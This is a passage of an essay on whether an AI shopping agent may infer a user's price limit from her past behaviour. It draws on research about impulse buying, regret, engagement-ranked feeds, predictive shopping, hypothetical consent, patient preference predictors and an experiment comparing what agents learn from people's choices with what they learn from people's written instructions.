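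Researchers know more about why people buy on impulse than about how they feel afterwards. *Impulse buying* (Iyer, Blut and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that pools earlier studies covering 231 samples and more than 75,000 consumers. The main triggers were personality, motives, available time and money, and marketing, and self-control and mood explained part of their effect. The model ends at the purchase, so it cannot show how many impulse purchases people later regret.

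Buying on impulse can also be enjoyable. *Antecedents and consequences of impulse buying*, a meta-analysis of 100 articles, found a modest correlation of 0.27 between impulse buying and pleasure in the purchase. *Post-purchase effects of impulse buying* (2024), a research review, describes impulse buying as cyclic. Iyer and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that people who have enjoyed buying on impulse are likely to do it again. A run of late-night purchases may therefore reflect satisfaction as easily as a loss of control.

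Iyer and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers spend an average of $5,400 a year on impulse purchases, but it doesn't measure how much of that spending they regret. *The Psychology of BNPL* (2026), a systematic review of research on "buy now, pay later" credit, found that researchers had studied impulse purchases extensively but regret relatively little. Without a reliable rate of regret, an agent that classifies a purchase as impulsive still can't tell how likely the user is to disown it.

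### A feed that learned from engagement

Social media companies have long relied on users' behaviour to infer their preferences. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or spend at least two minutes on it.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets shuffled together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

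Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Its political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement-based feed increased the time people spent on the platform, the company's usual measure of success.

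Neither difference in ratings is large, and the overall result suggests that engagement carries some information about what people want. But engagement pointed the wrong way for political tweets, which can hold people's attention by making them angry. A shopping agent could fail in a similar way if it predicts a user's groceries well but her flash-sale purchases badly, and a good average score would hide the problem.

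The survey answers also have weaknesses. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and judging tweets one at a time differs from scrolling. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked roughly 20 tweets for each participant, using that person's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People might not endorse such a feed if they thought about it for longer than they spend on a survey question.

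Later research on X (formerly Twitter) suggests the same. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study that compared 715 users' answers to a questionnaire about their values with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, told 404 Media that the algorithm seems to learn especially from replies. People reply to posts that outrage them, and the algorithm then shows them more of them.

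A shopping agent could create the same loop. If it sees that the shopper bought headphones in a flash sale and starts alerting her to other flash sales, her record will fill up with flash-sale purchases, which are doubtful evidence of what she wants. But a service can stop targeting engagement without becoming less pleasant. Northwestern (2026) reported an experiment in which a feed reduced the reach of toxic posts and very frequent posters without making the platform less enjoyable.

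### Two processes in one user

A company could respond by collecting more behavioural data. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model in which more of this data doesn't help, even if the company cares only about the user's welfare. The paper compares the company to a host who sees guests empty a bowl of crisps and refills it to please them, although some of them hoped the bowl would go away.

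In the model, a person views a stream of items, such as videos, and two processes determine whether she goes on. The impulsive process reacts to the item in front of her. With probability p, the item triggers this process and she moves on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective process determines whether she continues. After each item, there is a probability q that more items still have value to the reflective process. Otherwise, all further items are worth nothing to it. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

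Let v be the average value of an item while the reflective process is still interested, and let W be the value of whatever else she could be doing. A session then has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. The second consists of items she watches only because the impulsive process keeps her there. It lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. If she visits at all, her expected session length T and net benefit S are:

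T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The company observes T but not S. The table compares two kinds of content, with v = 4 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly worthwhile | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Mostly moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Sessions with the two kinds of content are equally long on average, but the first kind is worth seven times as much to her. The company could not detect this difference by recording more sessions. A session's length is the sum of its two phases, and swapping p and q only swaps their roles in that sum, so each possible length has the same probability in both cases.

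Experiments that measure only session length can make matters worse. Suppose the company starts with the second kind of content and makes it more moreish. As long as she keeps visiting, each change lengthens her sessions and so looks like an improvement in the company's data. But when p reaches 6/7, the average session has grown from six items to eight and her net benefit has fallen from 2 to zero. If p rises any further, visiting is no longer worthwhile for her and she stops coming.

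Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective process as the person's actual preferences, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found an observer needs. Even with that assumption, the session data is still ambiguous.

Other kinds of data may help where more of the same kind doesn't. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after a session how satisfied they are, and checking whether the changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction. The decision to visit is also informative, because in their model the reflective process makes that decision. For a shopper, the equivalent would be whether she went looking for headphones or followed an alert about a sale. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, however, that the reflective process correctly predicts how a visit will turn out. People can predict wrongly, as the gym members apparently did, and so may keep coming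 back to something that isn't worth their while.

### What regret can show

Regret seems to be the missing evidence, because it is the person's own judgment of her choice. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss "regretful use", the time people spend on a platform beyond what they wanted. In their model, it equals p/(1 − p), the average length of the second phase, so it directly measures moreishness.

They warn against trying to minimise regretful use. Someone who never visits has none, just as an agent that never buys anything causes no regretted purchases. Content may also become more enjoyable as it becomes more moreish. Suppose W = 1, q = 0.5 and the value of an item is 2 + 2p. With p = 0, the user watches nothing she didn't want and her net benefit is 2. With p = 0.5, she watches one unwanted item on average, but her net benefit rises to 3.

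Regret can also follow a sound decision that turned out badly. Suppose the shopper can buy refurbished headphones for $100, with a 10% chance that they fail beyond repair and she must buy a new pair for $165. The refurbished pair costs her $116.50 on average, so it is a sensible choice if she doesn't mind the risk. One buyer in ten will still pay $265 and wish she had bought new. An agent that treated her regret as proof of a mistake would steer her away from a sensible choice.

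New information has a similar effect. If the shopper pays $165 and sees the same pair for $120 a week later, she may regret the purchase even if she correctly judged what the headphones were worth to her. The agent should learn to compare prices more carefully, but it has no reason to lower its estimate of her limit. To separate these cases, it could ask her whether she would make the same decision knowing only what she knew at the time.

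Guilt is harder to interpret. Iyer and colleagues cite research in which women were more likely than men to feel regret, or a mixture of pleasure and guilt, after buying on impulse. A shopper who feels guilty about expensive headphones may be applying a standard she accepts, such as a promise to save for a house. Or she may feel guilty because she grew up in a family that disapproved of luxuries, and still be glad to own the headphones. Only the first kind of guilt is good evidence that she doesn't endorse the purchase.

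Even regret about the decision itself depends on when the person looks back, as with Joe and his cake. Someone who joins a gym in January and regrets it in March may be wrong both times about what she will do in April. Her regret deserves more weight if she expected it beforehand, if it returns after similar purchases, and if she acts on it, for example by blocking sales emails. These signs make it more likely that she is rejecting the way she chose and not just the outcome.

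### Signals an agent could use

A return is the clearest sign of dissatisfaction in most shopping records, but it doesn't show why the shopper sent the product back. Someone who returns headphones may have disliked the price, sound or colour, or ordered two pairs intending to keep one. Keeping a product is weak evidence of approval, since the shopper may have missed the return deadline or decided that a $20 refund wasn't worth a trip to the post office. Return rates also depend on the shop's terms and any legal right to cancel, so an agent can't compare them directly across sellers.

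People who cancel a subscription no longer want to pay for it, but they may cancel late. In the health club records, an average of 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and her cancellation. Members with monthly contracts were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those with annual contracts, even though the annual members had come more often at the start. Annual contracts expired unless the member renewed, while monthly ones continued until she cancelled. The date of a member's last visit would therefore indicate when she lost interest better than her payments would.

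**Unused goods** can show that a purchase didn't work out as planned, even if the buyer never returned it or complained. If she went to the gym three times on a $75 contract, the agent has reason to suggest passes. But low use doesn't always mean low value, because people buy fire extinguishers and spare chargers hoping they'll rarely need them. The agent needs to know how much use the buyer expected. It also needs records of use, which for headphones could mean tracking when she listens, and she may reasonably refuse to allow that.

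**Choices made in advance** are the only one of these signals an agent can get before it spends any money. It could ask the shopper for a spending limit before the sale begins and compare her answer with what she does at midnight. The snack experiment suggests asking more than once and in different moods, and the gym study suggests checking any forecast against past use. If she says she will wear the headphones every day, the agent could check how often she used the last pair.

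Combining signals helps only if they don't share the same weakness. A return, a refund request and an angry review of one faulty pair count as a single piece of evidence because they all stem from the same fault. A price limit the shopper set in advance, an earlier pair she never used and a return she made because of the price would be much stronger evidence that $165 is too much, and can justify the agent in holding back. A lack of regret doesn't similarly justify spending more, since a shopper who is happy with a $150 pair hasn't agreed to let an agent spend $165.

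In the headphones example, the easiest improvement would be to find out why she returned the $180 pair. If she returned them because of the price, the agent has a reason to leave that purchase out of its estimate. If they hurt her ears, she was still willing to pay $180 that night, and the agent should look for a softer pair.

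## Charging people for what they would have bought

The shopper's record is a poor guide to her limit. But suppose better data let her agent predict almost without error whether she would accept $165. Would it still need her approval before spending her money? In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explored a similar question through what he called predictive shopping. In his example, an online bookseller's algorithm predicts which books a customer will buy and is right 99% of the time, so the seller sends her the books and charges her credit card before she orders them.

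### Surveys of predictive shopping

Sunstein asked about 70 university students to suppose that their favourite online bookseller had gathered a great deal of information about their preferences and thought it knew what they would want before they did. He then asked whether they would approve if the seller enrolled them, without their explicit consent, in a scheme that sent them books it knew they would purchase and billed their credit card. They could return any book for a refund or leave the scheme. Of the students, 84% disapproved, and 70% said they would not enroll by choice.

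A nationally representative sample of just under 500 Americans was more receptive, with 41% saying they would enroll and 29% approving of enrollment without consent. The margin of error was 4.5 percentage points. For the much smaller student sample, it would be about 12 points even if the students had been chosen at random.

The gap between the two national figures means that, if the same people answered both questions, at least 12% of the sample would have joined the scheme but did not approve of a seller that signed them up without asking. They can't be objecting to the books or the bills, since they would have accepted both.

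The question also described books that the seller "knew" they would purchase. Taken literally, this rules out error, yet 71% of the national sample still disapproved of automatic enrollment. Some respondents may not have believed it, since anyone who has seen a shop's recommendations has reason to doubt that the shop knows what they will buy.

Sunstein also asked about a home monitor that would detect when household goods such as soap or toilet paper had run out, buy more and bill the user's card. Among the students, 69% approved of this even without their explicit consent, although most had rejected the same arrangement for books. For the national sample, the article reports that 38% approved of automatic purchase and 32% would enroll, but its comment on these figures contradicts them. In another account of the survey, Sunstein wrote that 31% approved without consent and 38% would sign up.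 That matches the pattern for books, so the article probably swapped the two results. Either way, most of the national sample rejected both versions.

Sunstein thought the students might be keener because they were young and used to such technology. In *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book on the same subject, Doerfler suggests instead that they were keener because they were Harvard undergraduates, probably much wealthier than the other respondents and less afraid of automatic charges. He cites a Federal Reserve study in which 47% of Americans could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. For people in that position, the timing of a $20 purchase matters. Even if a monitor correctly predicts that a family will buy toilet paper this month, it may be a mistake to charge them two days before payday.

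The same problem can arise with books. A customer might well buy each of ten books over a year but be unable to pay for all ten in March. If she were charged for them all that month, she would face a bill she would never have run up herself, even if every prediction that she would buy a book was correct.

Attitudes may have changed since 2014. UBNow's *Will AI spell an end to shopping?* (2026) describes a paper in which the law professor Mark Bartholomew forecasts that AI agents will take over marketplace decisions from people. But the recent survey that Shimizu and colleagues cite suggests that most people still want to approve purchases themselves.

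### An argument for asking

The people who would join the scheme but want the seller to ask first may have something like this argument in mind:

1. A binding commitment changes what the user owes. Before the agent accepts the seller's offer, the shopper owes nothing, and afterwards she owes $165.
2. The power to make this change belongs to the user. She exercises it by an act, either by making the commitment herself or by authorising someone to make it for her.
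3. A prediction that she would perform this act is not the act.
4. An inferred limit, however accurate, therefore gives the agent no authority to commit her until she approves it.

The power in the second premise is what philosophers call a normative power, the ability to change what people owe or may do by deciding to change it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, treats consent as an example. If I consent, you may use my property, and related acts, such as making a contract, create duties. These powers take effect only when someone uses them. On this view, the fact that a person would have consented does not give permission, just as a runner does not earn a medal for a race she would have won.

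It is less clear what kind of act is necessary. In *Do We Have Normative Powers*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a person exercises a normative power by willing a normative change, and need not communicate it to anyone. Joseph Raz's definition of consent, quoted in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, is more demanding. For Raz, consent is behaviour by someone who believes that it will change another's normative situation, that it will do so because they hold this belief, and that observers will understand it that way.

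The shopper's purchase record meets neither standard. When she bought the $150 headphones, she agreed to pay that shop for that pair, and gave no thought to what an agent might later do with her card. Chang's view allows for a case where the shopper has privately resolved to pay up to $170 and the agent correctly infers it. The agent has then detected a real decision instead of predicting one. But she still has not decided that the agent may spend that amount for her.

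Raz also gives the example of a park with a notice that everyone who enters must obey certain rules. A visitor usually intends to enjoy the park, not to take on an obligation. A shopping app might display a notice that anyone who uses it accepts the purchases it makes. On Raz's definition, someone who opens the app to compare headphones has not consented to buy any.

The second premise needs to be restricted to purchases, because people acquire many obligations without choosing them, such as taxes or compensation for damaging a neighbour's fence. The premise is plausible for purchases because they are meant to be voluntary. A bookseller that could create a debt by predicting a purchase would have a power more like a government's power to tax.

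### What someone would have agreed to

Medicine provides an apparent counterexample to the argument. Enoch describes a patient who arrives at an emergency room unconscious and needs a blood transfusion. A transfusion usually requires consent, which she can't give, but the doctors are permitted to go ahead, apparently because she would have agreed. In another example, someone is about to step onto an unstable bridge and there is no time to explain the danger. It seems permissible to hold him back even though he is refusing, because he would agree if he knew the bridge was unstable.

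In both cases, however, the predicted consent may matter less than it seems to. Enoch sets out an objection he calls the Transitivity Argument. Suppose the transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented to it. She would have consented for reasons such as wanting to live and caring about her family. If the permission depends on the predicted consent, and the predicted consent depends on those reasons, then the permission depends on the reasons. The prediction then matters, if at all, only as evidence that the reasons exist.

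This objection leaves the bookseller with a weak justification. The seller says it may charge the customer because she would have bought the book. She would have bought it because she would enjoy it and thinks it worth $25. So the seller's justification is, in effect, that the book is worth the money to her, and few people would accept that from a door-to-door salesman as a reason to charge them.

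Enoch combines this with the earlier objection to form a dilemma, using a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Consent might matter because it shows that a person's will is engaged, or because it shows that she has good reasons. Predicted consent shows only that her will would have been engaged. If her reasons are what matter, they can justify the action without predicted consent.

Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes makes a moral difference of its own. He distinguishes two things people may want when they want autonomy. They may want nonalienation, which means that what happens to them fits their own deep commitments, or sovereignty, which means having the final say. He argues that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. If an unconscious patient has refused transfusions all her life on religious grounds, doctors who know this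 have a reason unrelated to her health to withhold one, because doing so respects her commitments even though she cannot decide.

The distinction helps with the shopping agent because spending money is a matter of sovereignty. An agent that predicts accurately can buy headphones that suit the shopper and fit her values, but she hasn't had the final say if it closes the deal before she decides.

An agent may still use inferred preferences to decide what not to buy. If it infers that a user avoids a certain manufacturer for ethical reasons, it can leave that company's headphones off its list without asking her. If the inference is wrong, she may miss a good pair, but she will not owe anyone money. The autonomy argument applies only when the agent uses an inference to commit her to a purchase.

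### Endorsement and the regress

Some theories of autonomy give more weight to what the user endorses than to what she does. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on that craving. When he takes the drug, he acts on his strongest desire at that moment, but he rejects that desire. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's preferences and accept them or try to change them, and added that this reflection must be free of manipulation.

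On these theories, an agent that correctly inferred the shopper's endorsed limit might seem to have enough authority to act on it. It might even serve her autonomy better than an agent that obeyed her instructions. If she dislikes the way she shops at midnight but orders the $180 headphones anyway, the obedient agent helps her act on a desire she rejects.

Critics, including the philosopher Gary Watson, asked why a desire about a desire should have this special standing. The shopper's wish to be thrifty is also a desire, and she may have picked it up from her parents or from an article she read that morning. If it counts only when she endorses it, she needs a third desire in order to endorse it, then a fourth, and so on. But if it counts without endorsement, it's unclear why her desire for the headphones needed any.

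Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Dworkin's condition suggests ending it by checking how she formed her view instead of looking for a higher one. Both replies are hard to apply for an agent that relies on inference. A decisive commitment looks much like an act, so the agent would again need something from the user. And a shopping record rarely shows whether advertising or family pressure shaped the user's opinions about thrift.

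The autonomy argument avoids the regress because it doesn't require the shopper to endorse her approval. If she approves $165 with some misgivings, she has still approved it, and the seller can rely on that. But tired or careless approvals count too. Endorsement still matters for how the agent behaves before she approves anything. If the agent has good evidence that she disowns her midnight purchases, it can wait until morning to ask, provided the offer will last that long.

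### The choice not to choose

Sunstein gives two replies to people who insist on asking the customer first. One is that very little seems to be lost when the algorithm is nearly perfect. The customer gets the books she would have ordered, at prices she would have paid, without ordering them. One book in a hundred is a mistake, and she can return it.

He thinks whether people should choose for themselves depends largely on the cost of making decisions and the cost of errors. Let a be the algorithm's accuracy, e the loss from a wrong purchase, and k the cost to the user of deciding for herself, in time and bother. If she never makes mistakes herself, automatic purchase is cheaper for her when (1 − a)e is less than k, that is, when a is greater than 1 − k/e. The table shows the accuracy this requires if deciding costs her the equivalent of $1.

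| Purchase | Loss if wrong | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Soap | $5 | 80% |
| Book | $25 | 96% |
| Headphones at $165, if her limit is $130 | $35 | 97% |
| Nonrefundable flight | $500 | 99.8% |

An algorithm that is right 99% of the time easily passes the test for books and soap but fails it for the flight. If the user also makes mistakes, the required accuracy is lower still. Doerfler stresses that people overloaded with options often choose carelessly, so it is fair to compare the algorithm with how they actually choose.

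Sunstein recognises that the two costs don't account for how people learn and develop their tastes and values by choosing. A bookseller that predicts from past purchases may never send a reader the book that would have changed her interests. Doerfler answers that a designer could require the algorithm to include some unfamiliar items. He adds that he never gets round to choosing the Scandinavian films he might enjoy.

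They also disagree about voting. Sunstein would object to a system that automatically cast people's votes for the party they had supported before, since he believes voters should actively engage with the decision. Doerfler asks why a prediction should not count as the vote of a citizen who otherwise wouldn't vote.

Buying soap doesn't have to contribute to a person's self-development. A user whose agent buys soap automatically loses only the chance to refuse that purchase, which is a small loss if she would rarely have refused and can return the soap. The agent still acts without authority, but its fault is like that of a friend who borrows a book without asking, knowing she would have lent it. So the autonomy argument can be sound and still give little reason to worry about soap. The argument matters more for the headphones, where more money is at stake and the agent's estimate of her limit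 is weak.

Sunstein's other reply is that requiring people to choose can override what they want. Many people would prefer not to choose their own health or retirement plans, and may pay a trusted person or institution to choose for them. They may be short of time, or know that they lack information or tend to make certain mistakes. *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism* (Sunstein, 2014) argues that an institution that forces such people to choose is probably acting paternalistically, even if it claims to be protecting their freedom.

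This objection is strong against a rule that users must confirm every purchase even if they don't want to, but much weaker against an agent that asks for confirmation until the user tells it to stop. Sunstein makes the same distinction, arguing that active choosing is coercive only when people can't opt out of it.

The objection also doesn't help a bookseller that enrolls people without asking, because choosing not to choose is still a choice, and the customer makes it by an act. Enrolling only customers who the seller predicts would have said yes doesn't solve the problem. Predicting that a customer would delegate is not the same as her delegating, just as predicting that she would buy a book is not the same as her buying it. Such a seller would select the people in the national survey who wanted the scheme but disapproved of automatic enrollment.

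### What enrolling covers

Sunstein's solution is to let customers actively choose to enroll. The bookseller asks the customer once whether she wants the scheme, and if she agrees, it may send books without asking about each one. This respects her power to decide and spares her repeated decisions. It is also a form of standing authorization, so its value depends on whether anyone can tell what she has authorized.

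Suppose a customer signs up for "books that you know I would buy", and the seller sends a cookery book that she would never have bought. On one reading, she authorised only books she would have bought, so she owes nothing for the cookery book. But then neither side can tell from the agreement which books she must pay for, because that depends on what she would have done in a hypothetical situation. On the other reading, she authorised whatever the seller's algorithm selects. The agreement is then clear, but she pays for the algorithm's mistakes, minus any refund.

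The difference between these readings is unimportant for the bookseller, because a customer can return the cookery book for a full refund under either. An agent that bargains with an outside seller usually can't offer the same protection. If the shopper tells it to "pay what I would pay" and it agrees to buy a pair for $165 on final sale, the seller will expect the money whether or not the agent estimated the shopper's price correctly. The law of agency governs how far the seller may rely on the agent's word.

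Her instruction also doesn't specify which of her past purchases to count, so the agent can't tell from it whether to accept an offer of $165. Her permission would be much more informative if the agent first showed her how it would handle a few sample offers, such as accepting $165 but refusing $185, so that she had some idea of what the method implied before approving it.

A permission can also be too broad over time. A reader who enrolls when she buys two books a month may not have agreed to buy eight, even if the algorithm correctly finds eight she would like. A monthly cap would settle how much she has agreed to spend without requiring her to examine each title, and having the permission expire at regular intervals would give her a chance to reconsider it.

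Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, argues that defaults based on each person's past choices have almost all the advantages of active choosing without the burden, if their designers are trustworthy and users can opt out. He compares them to the way spouses and close friends pick restaurants for each other. But a spouse usually doesn't profit from the choice, whereas the bookseller profits from every book the customer keeps and so has a reason to interpret her permission broadly.

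### Whether keeping the book counts as approval

A seller could instead skip enrollment and assume the customer approves of the purchase if she doesn't return the book within 30 days. But as with the retirement plans, doing nothing reveals little about what she wants. Sunstein adds that people stay with a default partly because they assume someone sensible chose it.

People can also value something more once they have it, as with the coffee mugs. When Sunstein surveyed law students, the median student would give up $6,000 in salary for two extra weeks of holiday, but students who imagined the law already gave them those weeks wanted a median of $13,000 to give them up. The customer may value a book on her shelf at $25 when she would have paid only $15 for it in the shop.

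This makes the bookseller's accuracy hard to measure. Suppose it sends 100 books, of which the customer would have bought 80. She dislikes the other 20 only slightly, so she returns one and keeps the rest. If the seller counts every book she keeps as a correct prediction, it will record 99% accuracy when the true figure is 80%. It can measure its accuracy only by holding back some of the books it predicts she would buy and seeing whether she orders them.

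An agent that learns from its own purchases has a similar problem. If it buys the $165 headphones and the shopper keeps them, it may raise its estimate of her limit and accept $175 next time. As it makes more purchases for her, her own decisions become a smaller share of its record.

### Patients who cannot be asked

Doctors and ethicists have debated a similar use of prediction for patients who can no longer make decisions. Relatives or other surrogates often decide for them under the standard of substituted judgment, choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains that most people leave no written instructions, and that the instructions that do exist often fail to address the situation that arises. Surrogates frequently guess wrong, and many find the responsibility distressing.

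In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the Patient Preference Predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, their idea was to survey many people about hypothetical treatments and relate the answers to characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. Doctors could then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would have wanted.

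Critics objected that this might fail to respect the patient even if the estimate was right. As *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the worry, the patient's own values should guide the decision, and correlations across a population don't reflect them. A retired Catholic teacher may want the same treatment as most retired Catholic teachers, but for reasons the statistics don't show. A shopping agent would do the equivalent if it set the shopper's limit at $165 because women of her age and income usually pay that much.

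*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing to fine-tune a language model on material from or about the individual patient. The proposal drew fifteen replies in one journal alone. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the debate, reports that an early prototype of a similar system reached up to 70.6% accuracy. Its developers, two of whom had earlier doubted that such a system was feasible in the near future, judged this at least as good as typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy.

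That figure is far below the 99% in Sunstein's example. Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a model built from interviews predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. On questions where people change their minds that quickly, 99% may be out of reach for any algorithm, however much it knows about them.

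A guess about a patient's wishes can still be worth using if it has a 70% chance of being right, because nobody can ask her, and withholding treatment while waiting for certainty is in effect a decision against it. A shopper can usually answer a message, and if she doesn't, the agent can let the offer lapse and she keeps her money. Predicted consent would also have to create a debt for the shopper, whereas for the patient it helps to justify treatment.

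Even in hospitals, supporters generally want the prediction to inform a person who has authority to decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made, and some surrogates worried that others might use the predictions to deny patients expensive care.

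The closest shopping case is a user on a long flight when a seller's offer is about to expire. She can't answer, and the agent may be fairly sure she would say yes. But she could have set a limit before she boarded, just as a patient can leave instructions while she is well.

Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a predictor could draft the patient's instructions while she can still read, correct and approve them. A shopping agent could do the same before its user's flight. It might propose a ceiling of $130 based on purchases she made when calm, and she could approve, change or delete that figure. If she changed it to $170, the agent could accept the seller's $165 while she was in the air, although its own estimate would have led it to refuse.

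## Learning from choices or from instructions

A traveller who sets a price ceiling before her flight tells the agent what she wants instead of leaving it to guess, but she may not describe her wishes well. Ellis and Huang tested whether an AI agent learns more from what people write or from what they choose.

### Thirteen choices and a prompt

The experiment used lotteries, each a list of sums of money and the chances of winning them. Ellis and Huang analysed the answers of 267 people, who first chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Later they chose from 13 new but similar pairs.

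For each person, one agent received the 13 earlier choices and another received only the prompt that person had written. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and tried to predict the 13 later choices. An agent's picks could determine a participant's bonus, which gave participants a reason to write their prompts carefully.

| What the agent had to go on | Later choices predicted correctly |
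|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between choices and prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at about two extra correct predictions for every five people. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time. Learning from the person's choices added nine points to that, and using the person's own prompt added six. So people's instructions improved predictions about two-thirds as much as their choices did.

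Two choices from the harder pairs were enough to match a prompt, but two from easy pairs, in which one lottery was plainly better, were not. Nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way, so the answer reveals little about the individual. In the headphones example, the agent learns more from the shopper's refusal at $140 than from her purchase at $90.

### What people leave out

Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices themselves, which suggests that written instructions can convey the same information but people have trouble writing them. People's prompts averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. People mentioned the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning far more often, while Claude wrote more about "expected value". But when Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts led to 71% accuracy, no better than people's own.

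These results count against the simple remedy of having the agent ignore past behaviour, and any limits it might infer from it, and act only on what the user writes. A shopper who writes "up to $130" may forget that she pays more for headphones that block out noise. An agent that had noticed this in her past purchases could ask her about it.

The results don't count against asking her to approve a particular deal, though. People in the experiment lost information when they had to describe in advance how they would choose. A request to confirm a $165 offer shows her an actual option, and Ellis and Huang judged both agents by what people chose when they saw the actual options.

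Claude's prompts were accurate, but nobody in the experiment read or approved them, so it's unclear whether people would have endorsed them.

### Picking the better agent

The results differed greatly between people, which the averages don't show. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of them, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

Each person also chose which agent should act for them. Among those whose two agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance. 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

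When a user lets an agent learn from her purchases, her decision is poor evidence that this method suits her best, though it can still give the agent permission to use it. She may also have good reasons to prefer written instructions even if they are less accurate, for example because she can read and change them.

An agent with both kinds of information has to decide which to follow when they conflict. In the experiment, the agent with the choices and the agent with the prompt made different predictions in about a quarter of cases. In these conflicts, an agent with both followed the prompt 67% of the time when it ran on Claude, but 49% of the time on GPT-5.4. If the shopper writes "nothing too expensive" but has bought headphones for $180, her agent's decision may depend on which company's model it uses.

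### Reversals that are hard to describe

Some people are harder to predict because their choices don't fit a single attitude to risk. The best-known examples come from the French economist Maurice Allais. Two decisions from Ellis and Huang's experiment illustrate a pattern of this type:

| Decision | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| High chances | $3 for certain | 80% chance of $4 |
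| Low chances | 25% chance of $3 | 20% chance of $4 |

People often take the certain $3 when the chances are high but try for $4 when they are low. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow this. It gives each sum a value, u, and multiplies that value by the chance of winning. If winning nothing has a value of zero, someone who takes the certain $3 must have

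u(3) > 0.8 × u(4).

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u(3) > 0.2 × u(4),

so she should take the safer option at low chances too. The low-chance decision is the same as the high-chance one with a hurdle in front of it, a draw that leaves her with nothing three times in four whichever option she picks. The theory's independence axiom says that a hurdle common to both options should not change her choice.

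Ellis and Huang checked each person's early choices for up to four reversals, counting this pattern, a related one and the opposite of each. A quarter of people showed none, and for them the two agents were about equally accurate. With each reversal, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent that had the prompt, but only 2.6 points lower for the agent that had the choices. One possible reason for the larger drop is that people with such patterns would have to explain how they feel about different probabilities as well as different sums.

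The shopper's noon and midnight limits pose a similar difficulty. If she says "I pay up to $130", she describes her calm days accurately but leaves out that she pays up to $190 late at night in a sale. She might not know this about herself, or might not want the agent to act on it.

### When copying a mistake counts as success

An agent in this experiment succeeds if it predicts what a person does next, so if she repeats a mistake, the agent scores well by repeating it.

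Suppose the shopper will receive ten offers of headphones at $165, five on calm days and five in late-night sales. She would refuse the calm-day offers, accept the late-night ones and regret all five purchases. An agent that copies her would match all ten of her choices, including the five she regrets. An agent that never pays more than $130 would refuse every offer, so it would match only five of her choices but make no purchase she regrets.

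Ellis and Huang recognise that where stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because people put too much weight on the present, a person's "true preferences may be unclear". This difficulty is fairly small in their lotteries, because the prizes are money and nobody faces temptation or time pressure. But the agent given people's choices had its clearest advantage among those who broke the independence axiom, and it is disputed whether breaking it is a mistake.

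The agent may not have learned to copy the reversals. Ellis and Huang also fitted a formula based on expected utility to each person's choices. The formula cannot reproduce the reversal in the table above, yet it predicted 75% of later choices, about as many as the agent.

### Letting people settle their own conflicts

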